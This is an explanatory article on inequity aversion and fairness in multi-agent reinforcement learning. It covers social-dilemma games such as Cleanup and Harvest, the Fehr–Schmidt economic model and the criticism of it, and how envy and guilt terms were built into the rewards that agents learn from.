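# Learned inequity aversion and fairness norms in multi-agent reinforcement learning

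## Social dilemmas that agents learn to play

Inequity aversion is a dislike of earning less, or more, than others. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt wrote a formula for it in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games reject unfair offers and pay to punish cheats. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added the formula to the rewards of computer programs that learn by trial and error, and some groups of these programs then cooperated where selfish ones had failed. This work is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies several such programs learning in a shared environment. It bears on whether designers can build fairness into artificial agents, and on how any group comes to agree on rules and punish free riders, who benefit from others' cooperation without contributing. Studying either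 question requires a setting in which selfishness does damage, and researchers have mostly used two small video games.

### Trial and error, alone and in company

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its surroundings at each time step, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. After a fixed number of steps, the episode ends and the game restarts. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

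Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A γ near 1 makes an agent far-sighted, and a γ near 0 makes it short-sighted (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). With γ at 0.99, a common setting, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. With γ at 0.9, it is worth about 0.00003 of an apple now.

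When several of these agents share a world, the simplest arrangement is for them to be independent learners. Each sees only a window around itself, receives only its own reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. But the others are learning too, so what an agent needs to learn depends on what its co-players are currently learning. If an agent has found a quiet corner of an orchard and its co-players then find the same corner, its return falls even though its policy and the rules have not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that this problem, usually called non-stationarity, is the basic difference from single-agent learning. In describing the "moving-target problem", the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that an agent cannot average the change away like random noise, because it comes from the structured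 learning of the other agents.

The mathematical guarantees for single-agent algorithms therefore no longer hold. According to another overview, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), independent learners may never converge in theory, although they often perform acceptably in practice. So in all but the simplest games, researchers can't work out on paper what a group of independent learners will do and have to run the group to find out.

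### When a game is a dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual has a reason to act selfishly and everyone ends up worse off if all of them do. The textbook version has two players who each choose, once, to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe it: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation) and S for cooperating with a defector (the sucker's payoff). The game is a dilemma when

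- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the sucker;
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, so players have both motives for defecting, greed and fear. Chicken involves only greed. Stag Hunt involves only fear, so a player would cooperate if sure that the partner would too.

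In a game of a thousand steps, players move, turn, pick things up and get in one another's way, and cooperation shows only in their behaviour over time. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore applied the labels "cooperative" and "defecting" to whole policies. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a game together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, whose long-run payoffs satisfy the inequalities above. Since cooperativeness comes in degrees, researchers have to choose a behaviour to measure and set a threshold. For a game about harvesting apples, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, count avoiding picking where apples are sparse as cooperation, and taking the last apples or attacking agents that have not done so as defection.

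Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to groups of any size N. Write C(x) for the average return of a cooperator when x of its N − 1 co-players cooperate, and D(x) for the return of a defector in the same company. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

1. C(N − 1) > D(0): all cooperating beats all defecting;
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): cooperating in good company beats cooperating alone;
3. D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear), or when x is large (greed), or both.

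A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the two curves against x. The higher curve at any x shows which choice gives the individual the larger payoff. The left end of the D curve is the payoff when everyone defects, and the right end of the C curve is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, x can only be 0 or 1, C rises from 0 to 3, and D rises from 1 to 4. Defection gives the individual more at both points, but each player gets 1 if everyone defects and 3 if everyone cooperates. In larger groups the curves may cross, and the individual's better choice changes at that number of cooperators.

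To draw a Schelling diagram for a real game, researchers need agents that reliably cooperate or defect, and they have obtained them in different ways. Hughes and colleagues changed the environment, for example by stopping some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of the standard games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used agents trained on the group's total reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. In their open-field harvesting game, an agent does better to cooperate if all its co-players do, but a single defector badly hurts everyone else, so the motive to defect is fear. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to care about the group or only about itself. In their variant of the same game, defection paid more however many co-players cooperated. Two diagrams of one game can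 disagree without either being wrong, because each describes the game as played by particular policies.

### Cleanup and Harvest

The two standard games represent two kinds of social dilemma. In a public goods dilemma, someone must make a personal sacrifice to provide a resource that everyone can use. In a commons dilemma, each agent must refrain from depleting a shared resource. The rules below come from Hughes and colleagues, who ran both games with five agents on a two-dimensional grid.

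In Cleanup, each apple an agent collects pays +1. Apples grow in a field, but only if a river some distance away is clean enough. On each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. The growth of apples falls in a straight line as waste builds up and stops altogether at that level. Every episode begins with the river saturated, so no one eats until someone has cleaned. Cleaning pays nothing, and it keeps the cleaner away from the field while others eat. (The paper's appendix gives the growth probability as 0.125 times the saturation, which would make apples thrive on filth. This contradicts the main text and is presumably a slip; 0.125 makes sense as the rate for a clean river.)

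In Harvest, collecting an apple again gives a reward of +1, but there is nothing to clean. The chance that a picked apple grows back rises steeply with the number of apples left within two grid squares. The exact rates differ between versions of the game. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced an earlier version in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, and apples in SocialJax grow back more slowly than in either that version or this one.

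| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues (SocialJax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

These are probabilities per step. At the rates in the middle column, a new apple takes an average of 20 steps to grow on a spot with three neighbours, 50 on a spot with two, and 200 on a spot with one, in an episode of 1,000 steps. Apples never regrow on a spot with no neighbours. Each apple an agent takes therefore slows regrowth on the spots around it, and once the last apple in a patch is picked, the patch stays empty for the rest of the episode. The agent that picks an apple gets all of it, while the whole group shares the loss. Raw scores are hard to compare across papers because the regrowth rates differ.

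In the version of Hughes and colleagues, both games also give every agent a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, while a miss subtracts nothing. The beam lets agents sanction each other, meaning that one agent can punish another for its behaviour. Each hit reduces the group's total reward by 51 apples' worth, because nobody receives the fine.

### Measuring how a group fares

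The return measures how well one agent has learned, but no single number does this for a group with mixed motives. Perolat and colleagues therefore proposed several metrics, and most later work has kept them.

Collective return is the total reward that all agents earn in an episode, with fines subtracted. The published formula also divides this total by episode length, which does not affect comparisons between runs of equal length.

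Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. With Rᵢ for the return of agent i,

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

Suppose three of five agents in Cleanup stay in the field and collect 20 apples each, while the other two do most of the cleaning and collect 5 each, for a total of 70. There are six pairs of one harvester and one cleaner, each with a gap of 15. The double sum counts every pair twice, so it comes to 180. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 70 = 700, so the Gini coefficient is about 0.26 and equality is about 0.74. If one agent took all 70 apples, equality would be 0.2, the lowest value possible for five agents with no negative returns. If each agent collected only one apple, equality would be 1. Equality can therefore be high when every agent does poorly, so it only makes sense alongside collective return. The measure also assumes positive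 incomes. Fines of 50 can push some returns below zero, and equality may then fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents receive their rewards. A group that picks steadily through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, while one that strips the orchard at an even pace by step 200 scores about 100. Two further measures suit particular games: the number of waste cells that agents clean in Cleanup, and "peace", the average number of agents that a rival's beam has not put out of play.

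### What selfish learners did

Leibo and colleagues began with pairs of independent learners, each with its own network and trained only on its own reward. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent from the game for a while, but the shooter gets no reward for hitting. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out. The agents learned highly aggressive policies when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. In a second game, Wolfpack, two hunters chase a prey, and both get more reward if both are close when it is captured. The agents hunted together more when the researchers raised the bonus for a joint capture or widened the area that counts as close.

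Although the payoffs in both games could form a Prisoner's Dilemma, a larger neural network made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the extra capacity going to the harder skill in each game. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, whereas hunting together is harder than hunting alone. More far-sighted agents, with a higher γ, defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this was probably because removing a rival brings a benefit only later.

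Perolat and colleagues studied larger groups in the harvesting game. They first checked that a single agent on a small map learns to harvest sustainably. Its policy was nearly optimal, so the learning algorithm could handle delayed regrowth. Groups went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents, which started out acting at random, wandered and ate the apples they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became good at harvesting, and every apple was gone about 500 steps into the episode. At the low point, they collected less than half of what they had collected when acting at random. From around episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

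The recovery came mainly from agents removing each other from the game and had little to do with restraint. The agents in this version carried a time-out beam, which removes its target for 25 steps without directly reducing either agent's reward. As apples grew scarce, agents learned to tag rivals and take the apples those rivals would have eaten. This left fewer agents harvesting at any moment, so the orchard survived. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the groups ended up harvesting much less sustainably.

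In a further experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small territory and harvest sustainably inside it, while the others generally depleted the rest of the map. When every agent had the beam but walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance, inequality rose, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the rewards for a long time. Exclusion thus preserved part of the commons by turning it into something like private property. In a Schelling diagram from late in training, for the choice between tagging and not tagging, the equilibrium is for everyone to tag, although the group would have earned most with seven non-taggers.

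Selfish agents still do poorly in these dilemmas, even with newer algorithms and faster computers. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues trained seven agents with a standard modern method. In Cleanup, agents rewarded only for their own apples ended with a mean return of 0, against 970 when every agent received the group's total. In open-field Harvest the figures were 67 and 420. But giving every agent the total makes credit assignment harder, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward, because an agent receives the same reward whether it cleaned or stood still. Cleanup agents that valued a co-player's apple at half their own reached 1,780, compared with 970 under full sharing. Some self-interest evidently helps learning, which is one reason to look for preferences between pure selfishness and complete sharing.

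Language models start with a great deal of knowledge about cooperation, but they also have trouble with both dilemmas. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues had teams of five copies of the same model play variants of both games with hidden rules. Each team played five trials and kept written notes from one trial to the next. None of the eight models kept the orchard alive for a full trial, although Claude Opus 5.5 delayed the collapse. In the cleaning game, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. For Claude and one other model this looked like a division of labour, since total cleaning and returns held up. Four others cleaned less and earned less, which is consistent with free riding. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." The instructions said that only an agent's own score counted, so the results show more about how these models behave under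 selfish instructions than about how they behave unprompted. Each model also had only three runs per game.

### Preference, behaviour and norm

When agents start to treat each other well or badly, it is easy to confuse built-in preferences with learned behaviour. Designers write a built-in preference, such as a penalty for earning more than others, into the reward before training starts. Learned behaviour is what the policy comes to do because of the rewards, and the preference does not determine it in advance. For example, an agent penalised for earning less than its neighbours can shrink the gap by picking more apples or by fining the neighbours, and which of these it learns depends on the game and the other agents.

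A norm is a group's shared pattern of approving some behaviour and sanctioning other behaviour. Counting punishments is not enough to show that a norm exists. In Perolat and colleagues' study, agents tagged each other constantly, but they did so to get at apples, and nothing in the results suggests that they spared careful harvesters or singled out greedy ones. They had learned aggression, not a norm or a preference about fairness. Evidence of a norm would be that many agents sanction the same conduct, including agents that gain nothing from that particular sanction. The group arrived at the norm by itself only if the designers did not choose which conduct would be sanctioned.

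## The economic model of inequity aversion

The inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents was first proposed to explain why people act fairly in some settings and selfishly in others. In laboratory bargaining, most people propose fairly even splits and turn down very low offers. In competitive markets they take as much as they can get, and in group projects without policing most of them end up contributing nothing. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt argued that inequity aversion could account for all of this behavior if only some people had it. In their account, the rules of the game determine whether the fair-minded or the selfish people shape the outcome.

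### The formula

Suppose n players finish a game with payoffs x₁, …, xₙ. The utility of player i, meaning how much that player values the outcome, is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ / (n − 1)) Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ / (n − 1)) Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other players. The first term is the player's own payoff. The second adds up how far ahead each better-off player is and weights the total by α (envy). The third adds up how far behind each worse-off player is and weights the total by β (guilt). Dividing by n − 1 stops the comparisons from growing more important just because the group is larger. Players compare themselves with each of the others but don't mind inequality among the others.

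Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and that β ≤ α. In a two-player game, a player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player would throw a dollar away to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 2 dollars at α = 1 and 1.25 dollars at α = 4.

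The condition β ≤ α means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt based it on earlier experiments in which people ranked different divisions of money. They believed that some people enjoy being ahead (a negative β), but left such people out of the model because including them would barely change the results of the games they studied. They also assumed that everyone in an experiment compares themselves with everyone else. That is reasonable for strangers assigned roles by lot, but much less obvious in a workplace, where people may compare themselves only with colleagues.

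### Contributing to a public good

Five players each hold 10 units and can put any part of them into a common project. Every unit contributed returns 0.4 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.6 but the group's total rises by 1. If all five contribute everything, each gets 0.4 × 50 = 20. If one player keeps all 10 units, that free rider gets 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26 and the other four get 16 each. A selfish player therefore keeps all 10 units.

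Guilt lowers the free rider's utility to 26 − 10β, because the free rider is 10 ahead of each of the four other players. This is below 20, the value of contributing, when β exceeds 0.6. In general, a player is willing to contribute when everyone else does if a + β ≥ 1, where a is the return to each player on each unit contributed.

Envy makes cooperation harder to sustain here. With one free rider, each contributor's utility is 16 − 2.5α. A contributor who also stops gets 22, the same as the first free rider and 10 more than each of the three remaining contributors, for a utility of 22 − 7.5β. Continuing to contribute is at least as good only if 3β − α ≥ 2.4. But α is at least β, so 3β − α is at most 2β, which is less than 2. One selfish player is therefore enough to end cooperation, because no contributor the model allows would keep contributing, however guilt-prone.

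Fehr and Schmidt proved a general version of this result. Let k be the number of players with a + β < 1. If k/(n − 1) > a/2, the game has only one equilibrium (a set of choices that no player would want to change alone), in which everyone contributes nothing. In the example, k/(n − 1) is 0.25 and a/2 is 0.2, so the condition holds. The result fits the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, in which 73% of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round. But a model in which everyone is selfish makes nearly the same prediction, so these experiments are weak evidence for inequity aversion.

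### When players can fine free riders

Now add a second stage, in which players see what everyone contributed and can fine one another. Each unit of fine costs the punisher c, which is less than 1. Selfish players would never pay for this, so in a purely selfish group the second stage changes nothing. But suppose that n′ of the n players are what Fehr and Schmidt call "conditionally cooperative enforcers", and that the others are selfish. Full contribution is then an equilibrium if every enforcer has a + β ≥ 1 and

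c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)].

The first condition ensures that enforcers feel enough guilt to contribute when everyone else does, and the second ensures that they feel enough envy to impose the threatened fine.

Let c be 0.2 in the five-player example, and let two players be enforcers with β = 0.6. The condition then requires each enforcer to have an α above 1.7. If a selfish player keeps the 10, each enforcer imposes a fine of about 5.6, which reduces the free rider's payoff from 26 to 14.9. Each enforcer pays about 1.1 to impose the fine, so their payoffs fall from 16 to 14.9 as well. The selfish player would get 20 by contributing, and therefore contributes, so no fines are imposed.

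The threat is credible because each unit of fine costs an enforcer 0.2 but narrows the gap to the free rider by 0.8, which a sufficiently envious player finds worthwhile. However, paying for fines leaves enforcers with less than the contributors who don't punish. When more contributors become enforcers, fewer are left to get ahead of them this way, so each enforcer needs less envy. A lone enforcer in this example would need an α above 4, while three enforcers would each need only about 0.93.

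Envy therefore leads contributors to stop contributing in the game without fines, but it discourages free riding in the game with them. The effect of fines also depends on c, the reward a punisher gives up for each unit taken from the target. In Cleanup and Harvest, c is only 0.02, because a hit from the fining beam takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

Under the same conditions, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. Fehr and Schmidt argue that people would settle on full contribution because it is equal and gives the group the highest total payoff. That is plausible for people who can reason about the game, but a group that learns by trial and error may not reach full contribution. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model cannot explain how play changes from round to round.

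In a rival model by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, people compare their own payoff with the group's average. Fehr and Schmidt point out that this gives contributors no reason to fine the free rider rather than another player. In the example, contributors have 16 and the average is 18, and fining any other player lowers the average by the same amount. Real punishers mostly fine free riders. In the experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter that Fehr and Schmidt's model was meant to explain, about 80% of subjects contributed everything in the last round when fines were possible.

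### Bargaining, markets and intentions

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder offered a share s below one half gets utility s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting, so rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 20% with α = 1/3 and a third with α = 1, and it stays below one half however large α is. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum and fewer than 4% were below 20%. Offers were similar in an Indonesian experiment with three months' income at stake.

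Proposers with β above 0.5 offer half. Those with a lower β offer as little as they think the responder will accept, so a generous offer may reflect fear of rejection. The dictator game removes that fear because the recipient must take whatever the other player gives. In this game, the model predicts that people give half if their β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. But in a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half, and 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the data refute this prediction. They fix it by letting guilt grow faster than the player's lead, which allows intermediate gifts but makes the model nonlinear.

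The model fits market experiments better. In one experiment, nine proposers competed to make a deal with a single responder, who could accept or reject only the highest offer. The responder was getting the entire sum within five or six rounds in each of four countries. The formula implies this result for any values of α and β. No proposer can prevent an unequal outcome, so even a very inequity-averse one would rather outbid the others than lose. Selfish behaviour is therefore poor evidence of selfish preferences when no individual can prevent the inequality.

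The formula also depends only on payoffs, not on how they came about. In a 1995 experiment, Sally Blount had either the proposer or a random device choose the offer. Some responders rejected low offers from the random device, as inequity aversion would suggest, but responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen the offer. If α measured only a dislike of unequal payoffs, it should have been the same in both cases. Other economists, including Matthew Rabin (1993) and Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher (2006), built models in which people reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones.

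Fehr and Schmidt reply that α and β can stand in for a concern with intentions, since people usually infer intentions from how fair an action's results are. They also cite experiments that found no effect of intentions. But if α and β do stand in for this concern, a value of α measured in one situation may not apply in another where people infer different intentions from the same payoffs.

### One population for several games

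To check whether a single population could produce all these results, Fehr and Schmidt chose a set of types that fits the ultimatum game and then applied it to the others. For the game with fines, they also assumed that the most envious people are the most guilt-prone:

| Share of people | α | β | Smallest share accepted | Share offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | any | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
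| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

With a = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the values in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, 61% of randomly drawn groups of four contain the enforcers needed for full contribution. Fehr and Schmidt judged this roughly consistent with the experiment, where 80% of subjects contributed everything.

In *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, the economist Avner Shaked (2006) objects to the way they chose these numbers. He points out that an offer of half shows only that a proposer's β is at least 0.5. Any value from there up to 1 would have fitted, but the game with fines requires at least 0.6. The ultimatum data also don't show whether envious people are guilt-prone. And the proof about enforcers assumes that everyone else is completely selfish, but the 30% with α = 0.5 are not.

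The last objection can probably be answered. Mildly averse players who have contributed still end up with more than a punished free rider, so they have no reason to disrupt the arrangement. The assumed link between envy and guilt matters much more. By the same arithmetic, if α and β were independent but the share of players with each value stayed the same, only about 24% of groups would contain the necessary enforcers.

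The argument over inequity aversion continued for several years. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the model as a case study in a call for stricter methods. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to find the only population that fits the data, and had described their own test as "rather crude". Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, sided with Fehr and Schmidt and called the critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked wrote in a rejoinder that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims.

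The critics seem to be right on this narrow point. The chosen population shows that the different results can be reconciled, which is much weaker than predicting them. But the general results about free riding and enforcers don't depend on the numbers chosen for that population, and according to Fehr and Schmidt, the critics don't dispute those results.

The two sides also disagree about what drives the behaviour. Binmore and Shaked think people probably arrive at the laboratory with various social norms, and that the experimenter's presentation of the game triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt object that without a list of norms, or a theory of which presentation triggers which, this explanation can fit any result after the fact. The objection is fair, but the explanation could still be true. Someone who fines a free rider may dislike being behind in general, or may be following a rule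 learned for that kind of situation, and researchers can rarely tell which from a single experiment.

### Estimates of α and β

Researchers have since estimated the two parameters many times. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates from 40 articles. The pooled average for α is 0.47, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.30 and 0.64. For β it is 0.33, with a 95% range of 0.27 to 0.40. On average, then, people seem to be averse to both kinds of inequality. The population in the table above has an average α of 0.85 and β of about 0.32, so the later estimates suggest much less envy than Fehr and Schmidt assumed, but about as much guilt.

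With these averages, a responder in the ultimatum game would reject offers below about 24%, which is realistic. In the five-player example, a free rider with β = 0.33 would have a utility of 22.7, more than the 20 from contributing. The average person would free ride even if everyone else contributed, so cooperation would depend on people with a β well above the average.

The estimates also vary widely around these averages. About 40% of the estimates of α are zero or negative. In studies that measured both parameters, α was larger than β only about 40% of the time, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption, and the two were essentially uncorrelated. Most of these estimates describe groups of subjects, so they are only indirect evidence about whether envy and guilt are correlated within a person. Estimates of α are higher in tasks where players respond to one another, while estimates of β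 are higher in tasks where one person simply chooses a division. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of publication bias, but correcting for it would change the averages to 0.34 for α and 0.40 for β, which reverses their order.

A negative α means that people like to see others do well even when the others are already ahead. This fits an objection from Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) and Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2004), who used simple choices between divisions of money to argue that many people care about the group's total payoff, or about the worst-off member, more than about equality. Suppose you can choose whether a stranger gets 10 or 15 while you get 10 either way. An envious person picks 10, and someone who cares about the total picks 15.

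In many other choices the motives are hard to separate, since helping someone poorer both reduces inequality and helps the worst off. A wish to raise the group's total payoff could explain contributions to a public good, but it can't explain why people reject low offers in the ultimatum game, since a rejection leaves both players with nothing. In their 2009 reply, Fehr and Schmidt accepted that concern for the group's total is a real motive that their model leaves out, but they defended the model as a simplification that is easy to work with.

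### Children in seven societies

Envy and guilt also appear at different ages. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided treats between two children seated face to face. One child, the actor, could accept the division or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Equal divisions gave each child one treat, while unequal ones gave the actor one and the other child four, or the reverse. The researchers counted children as averse to inequity if they rejected unequal divisions more often than equal ones.

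Children in all seven societies came to reject getting less than their partner, by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada but only by about 10 in Mexico. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda came to reject getting more, and they did so several years later. Blake and colleagues suggest that this second aversion depends more on culture. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain why Uganda resembled the United States and Canada, but the study could not test this. It also does not rule out that children elsewhere develop the aversion as adults.

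The early aversion may have little to do with fairness. A child who gives up one treat so that another child loses four could be applying a rule about equal shares or just trying not to fall behind a rival. The later aversion is hard to fit into the Fehr–Schmidt formula. A child who accepts four treats while the partner gets one has a utility of 4 − 3β, so rejecting them makes sense only if β is above 4/3. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out any β of 1 or more as implausible. Either guilt is much stronger in these children than the model allows, or some other motive is involved. Blake and colleagues mention one possible motive, a wish to be seen as a good partner.

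Experience may also shape both aversions after childhood. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues report that people can acquire either one by learning someone else's preferences (*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*).

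## Turning inequity aversion into a reward signal

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs once, at the end of the game. An agent in Cleanup or Harvest plays for 1,000 steps and learns from its reward at every step, so a designer who wants to give it envy or guilt has to decide when to compare the players' rewards and over what period. Hughes and colleagues found a workable method in 2018, and researchers were still using it in 2026.

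### Comparing agents that earn at different times

The simplest approach is to apply the formula to the rewards at each step. Suppose two agents take turns at a patch, one eating an apple on odd steps and the other on even steps. They finish the episode with equal totals, but on every step one receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0, so the formula penalises both of them every time. Another approach is to compare totals at the end of the episode. That measures the inequality correctly, but the agent then gets one penalty after 1,000 steps and has to learn which of its actions caused it.

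Hughes and colleagues compromised with a running total in which old rewards fade. The smoothed reward of agent j at step t is

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where rⱼ(t) is the extrinsic reward that the game pays on that step, γ is the discount factor, and λ is another number between 0 and 1, which the designer chooses. The total restarts at zero in each episode. Demir and colleagues, who use the same method, set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.9, which makes γλ about 0.89. With γλ at 0.9, the value in the examples below, an apple counts as 1 when an agent eats it, 0.35 ten steps later and 0.005 fifty steps later. An agent that eats at a steady rate has a smoothed reward of about ten times its average reward per step, so the number shows how well the agent has been doing lately. For the two agents taking turns, the gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.53. Smoothing reduces such false alarms but doesn't remove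 them.

At each step, agent i then learns from the reward

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

This is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with smoothed rewards in the two comparisons. The agent's own apples still enter unsmoothed, in the first term. (The published equation has an index slip in the guilt term, which, read literally, compares a co-player with itself. Demir and colleagues print the correct form. An earlier version of the paper, by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, multiplied each smoothed value by the current reward, so the comparison would have vanished whenever neither agent was eating.)

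Every agent observes the smoothed rewards of all the others at every step to make the comparison. This is a strong assumption, because outside a simulation people usually can't directly observe how rewarding an experience was for someone else.

The learning algorithm itself was a standard one, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). One output of the agent's network, the actor, gives the probability of each action. Another, the critic, gives V(s), a prediction of the discounted reward that will follow from situation s. After k steps the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic had predicted:

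A = u(t) + γu(t + 1) + … + γᵏ⁻¹u(t + k − 1) + γᵏV(s at t + k) − V(s at t).

If A is positive, the outcome was better than expected, and the algorithm makes the action at step t more likely. Because u includes the penalties, an agent learns to avoid inequality the same way it learns to find apples. To supply enough experience, twenty-four copies of each agent played at once in separate runs of the game.

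### How strong the preferences are

Hughes and colleagues tried many values of the two weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. Because the penalty here recurs on every step until the gap has faded, these values are not directly comparable with those from economics and don't necessarily indicate extreme envy with almost no guilt.

If an agent gets one apple ahead of everyone else and nothing further happens, it loses β immediately, 0.9β on the next step, 0.81β on the one after, and so on, for a total of 10β before discounting. A β of 0.05 therefore corresponds to a guilt parameter of about 0.5 in a one-shot game, somewhat above the pooled estimate of 0.33 for people. Similarly, an α of 5 corresponds to an envy parameter of 50, roughly a hundred times the human estimate of 0.47.

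The calculation also suggests why β has to be so small. With β above 0.1, the guilt penalty for each apple would exceed the apple's reward for an agent that is already ahead. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports that agents with a strong guilt term stopped eating in Cleanup. Even the two agents taking turns would each lose about 2.6 to envy every second step, more than the single apple each gains in that time.

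An example with two agents, A and B, shows how a preference about earnings can lead to punishment. B eats an apple on two successive steps while A earns nothing, so B's smoothed reward goes to 1 and then to 1.9. On the next step B eats nothing and the figure fades to 1.71. A has two options:

- If A does nothing, its reward is −5 × 1.71 = −8.55.
- If A hits B with the fining beam, A pays 1 and B loses 50. A's smoothed reward is now −1 and B's is 1.71 − 50 = −48.29. A is 47.29 ahead, which costs it 0.05 × 47.29 = 2.36 in guilt, for a reward of −1 − 2.36 = −3.36.

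Fining B is the less bad option, so training makes it more likely. If A and B had been level, the fine would have lowered A's reward by 3.45 with no benefit. Fining breaks even when B leads by about 0.68, so a single apple that B ate one step earlier is enough to make it worthwhile.

In a group of five, fining is much harder to justify. Each comparison carries only a quarter of the weight, and fining lowers A's own reward, so A falls further behind the three agents it did not hit. If none of those three is already behind A, the fine improves A's reward on that step only when the target's lead is above about 4.2. The target has to eat more than two apples every five steps to build up that lead over an agent that earns nothing. This threshold is only a rough guide, because a trained agent also takes later steps into account, including any change in the target's behavior. But it suggests that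 agents will mostly fine those that have been eating quickly for some time.

### Why it might help a group

Hughes and colleagues expected inequity aversion to help by changing both how much cooperation and defection are worth to an agent and how soon the agent learns their value.

In their appendix, they make the argument about payoffs with a Schelling diagram in which the curves for cooperators and defectors are straight lines. Fehr and Schmidt's contribution game also has straight lines. When x of the other four players contribute their 10 units, a contributor gets C(x) = 4 + 4x and a free rider gets D(x) = 10 + 4x, so free riding pays 6 more whatever the value of x.

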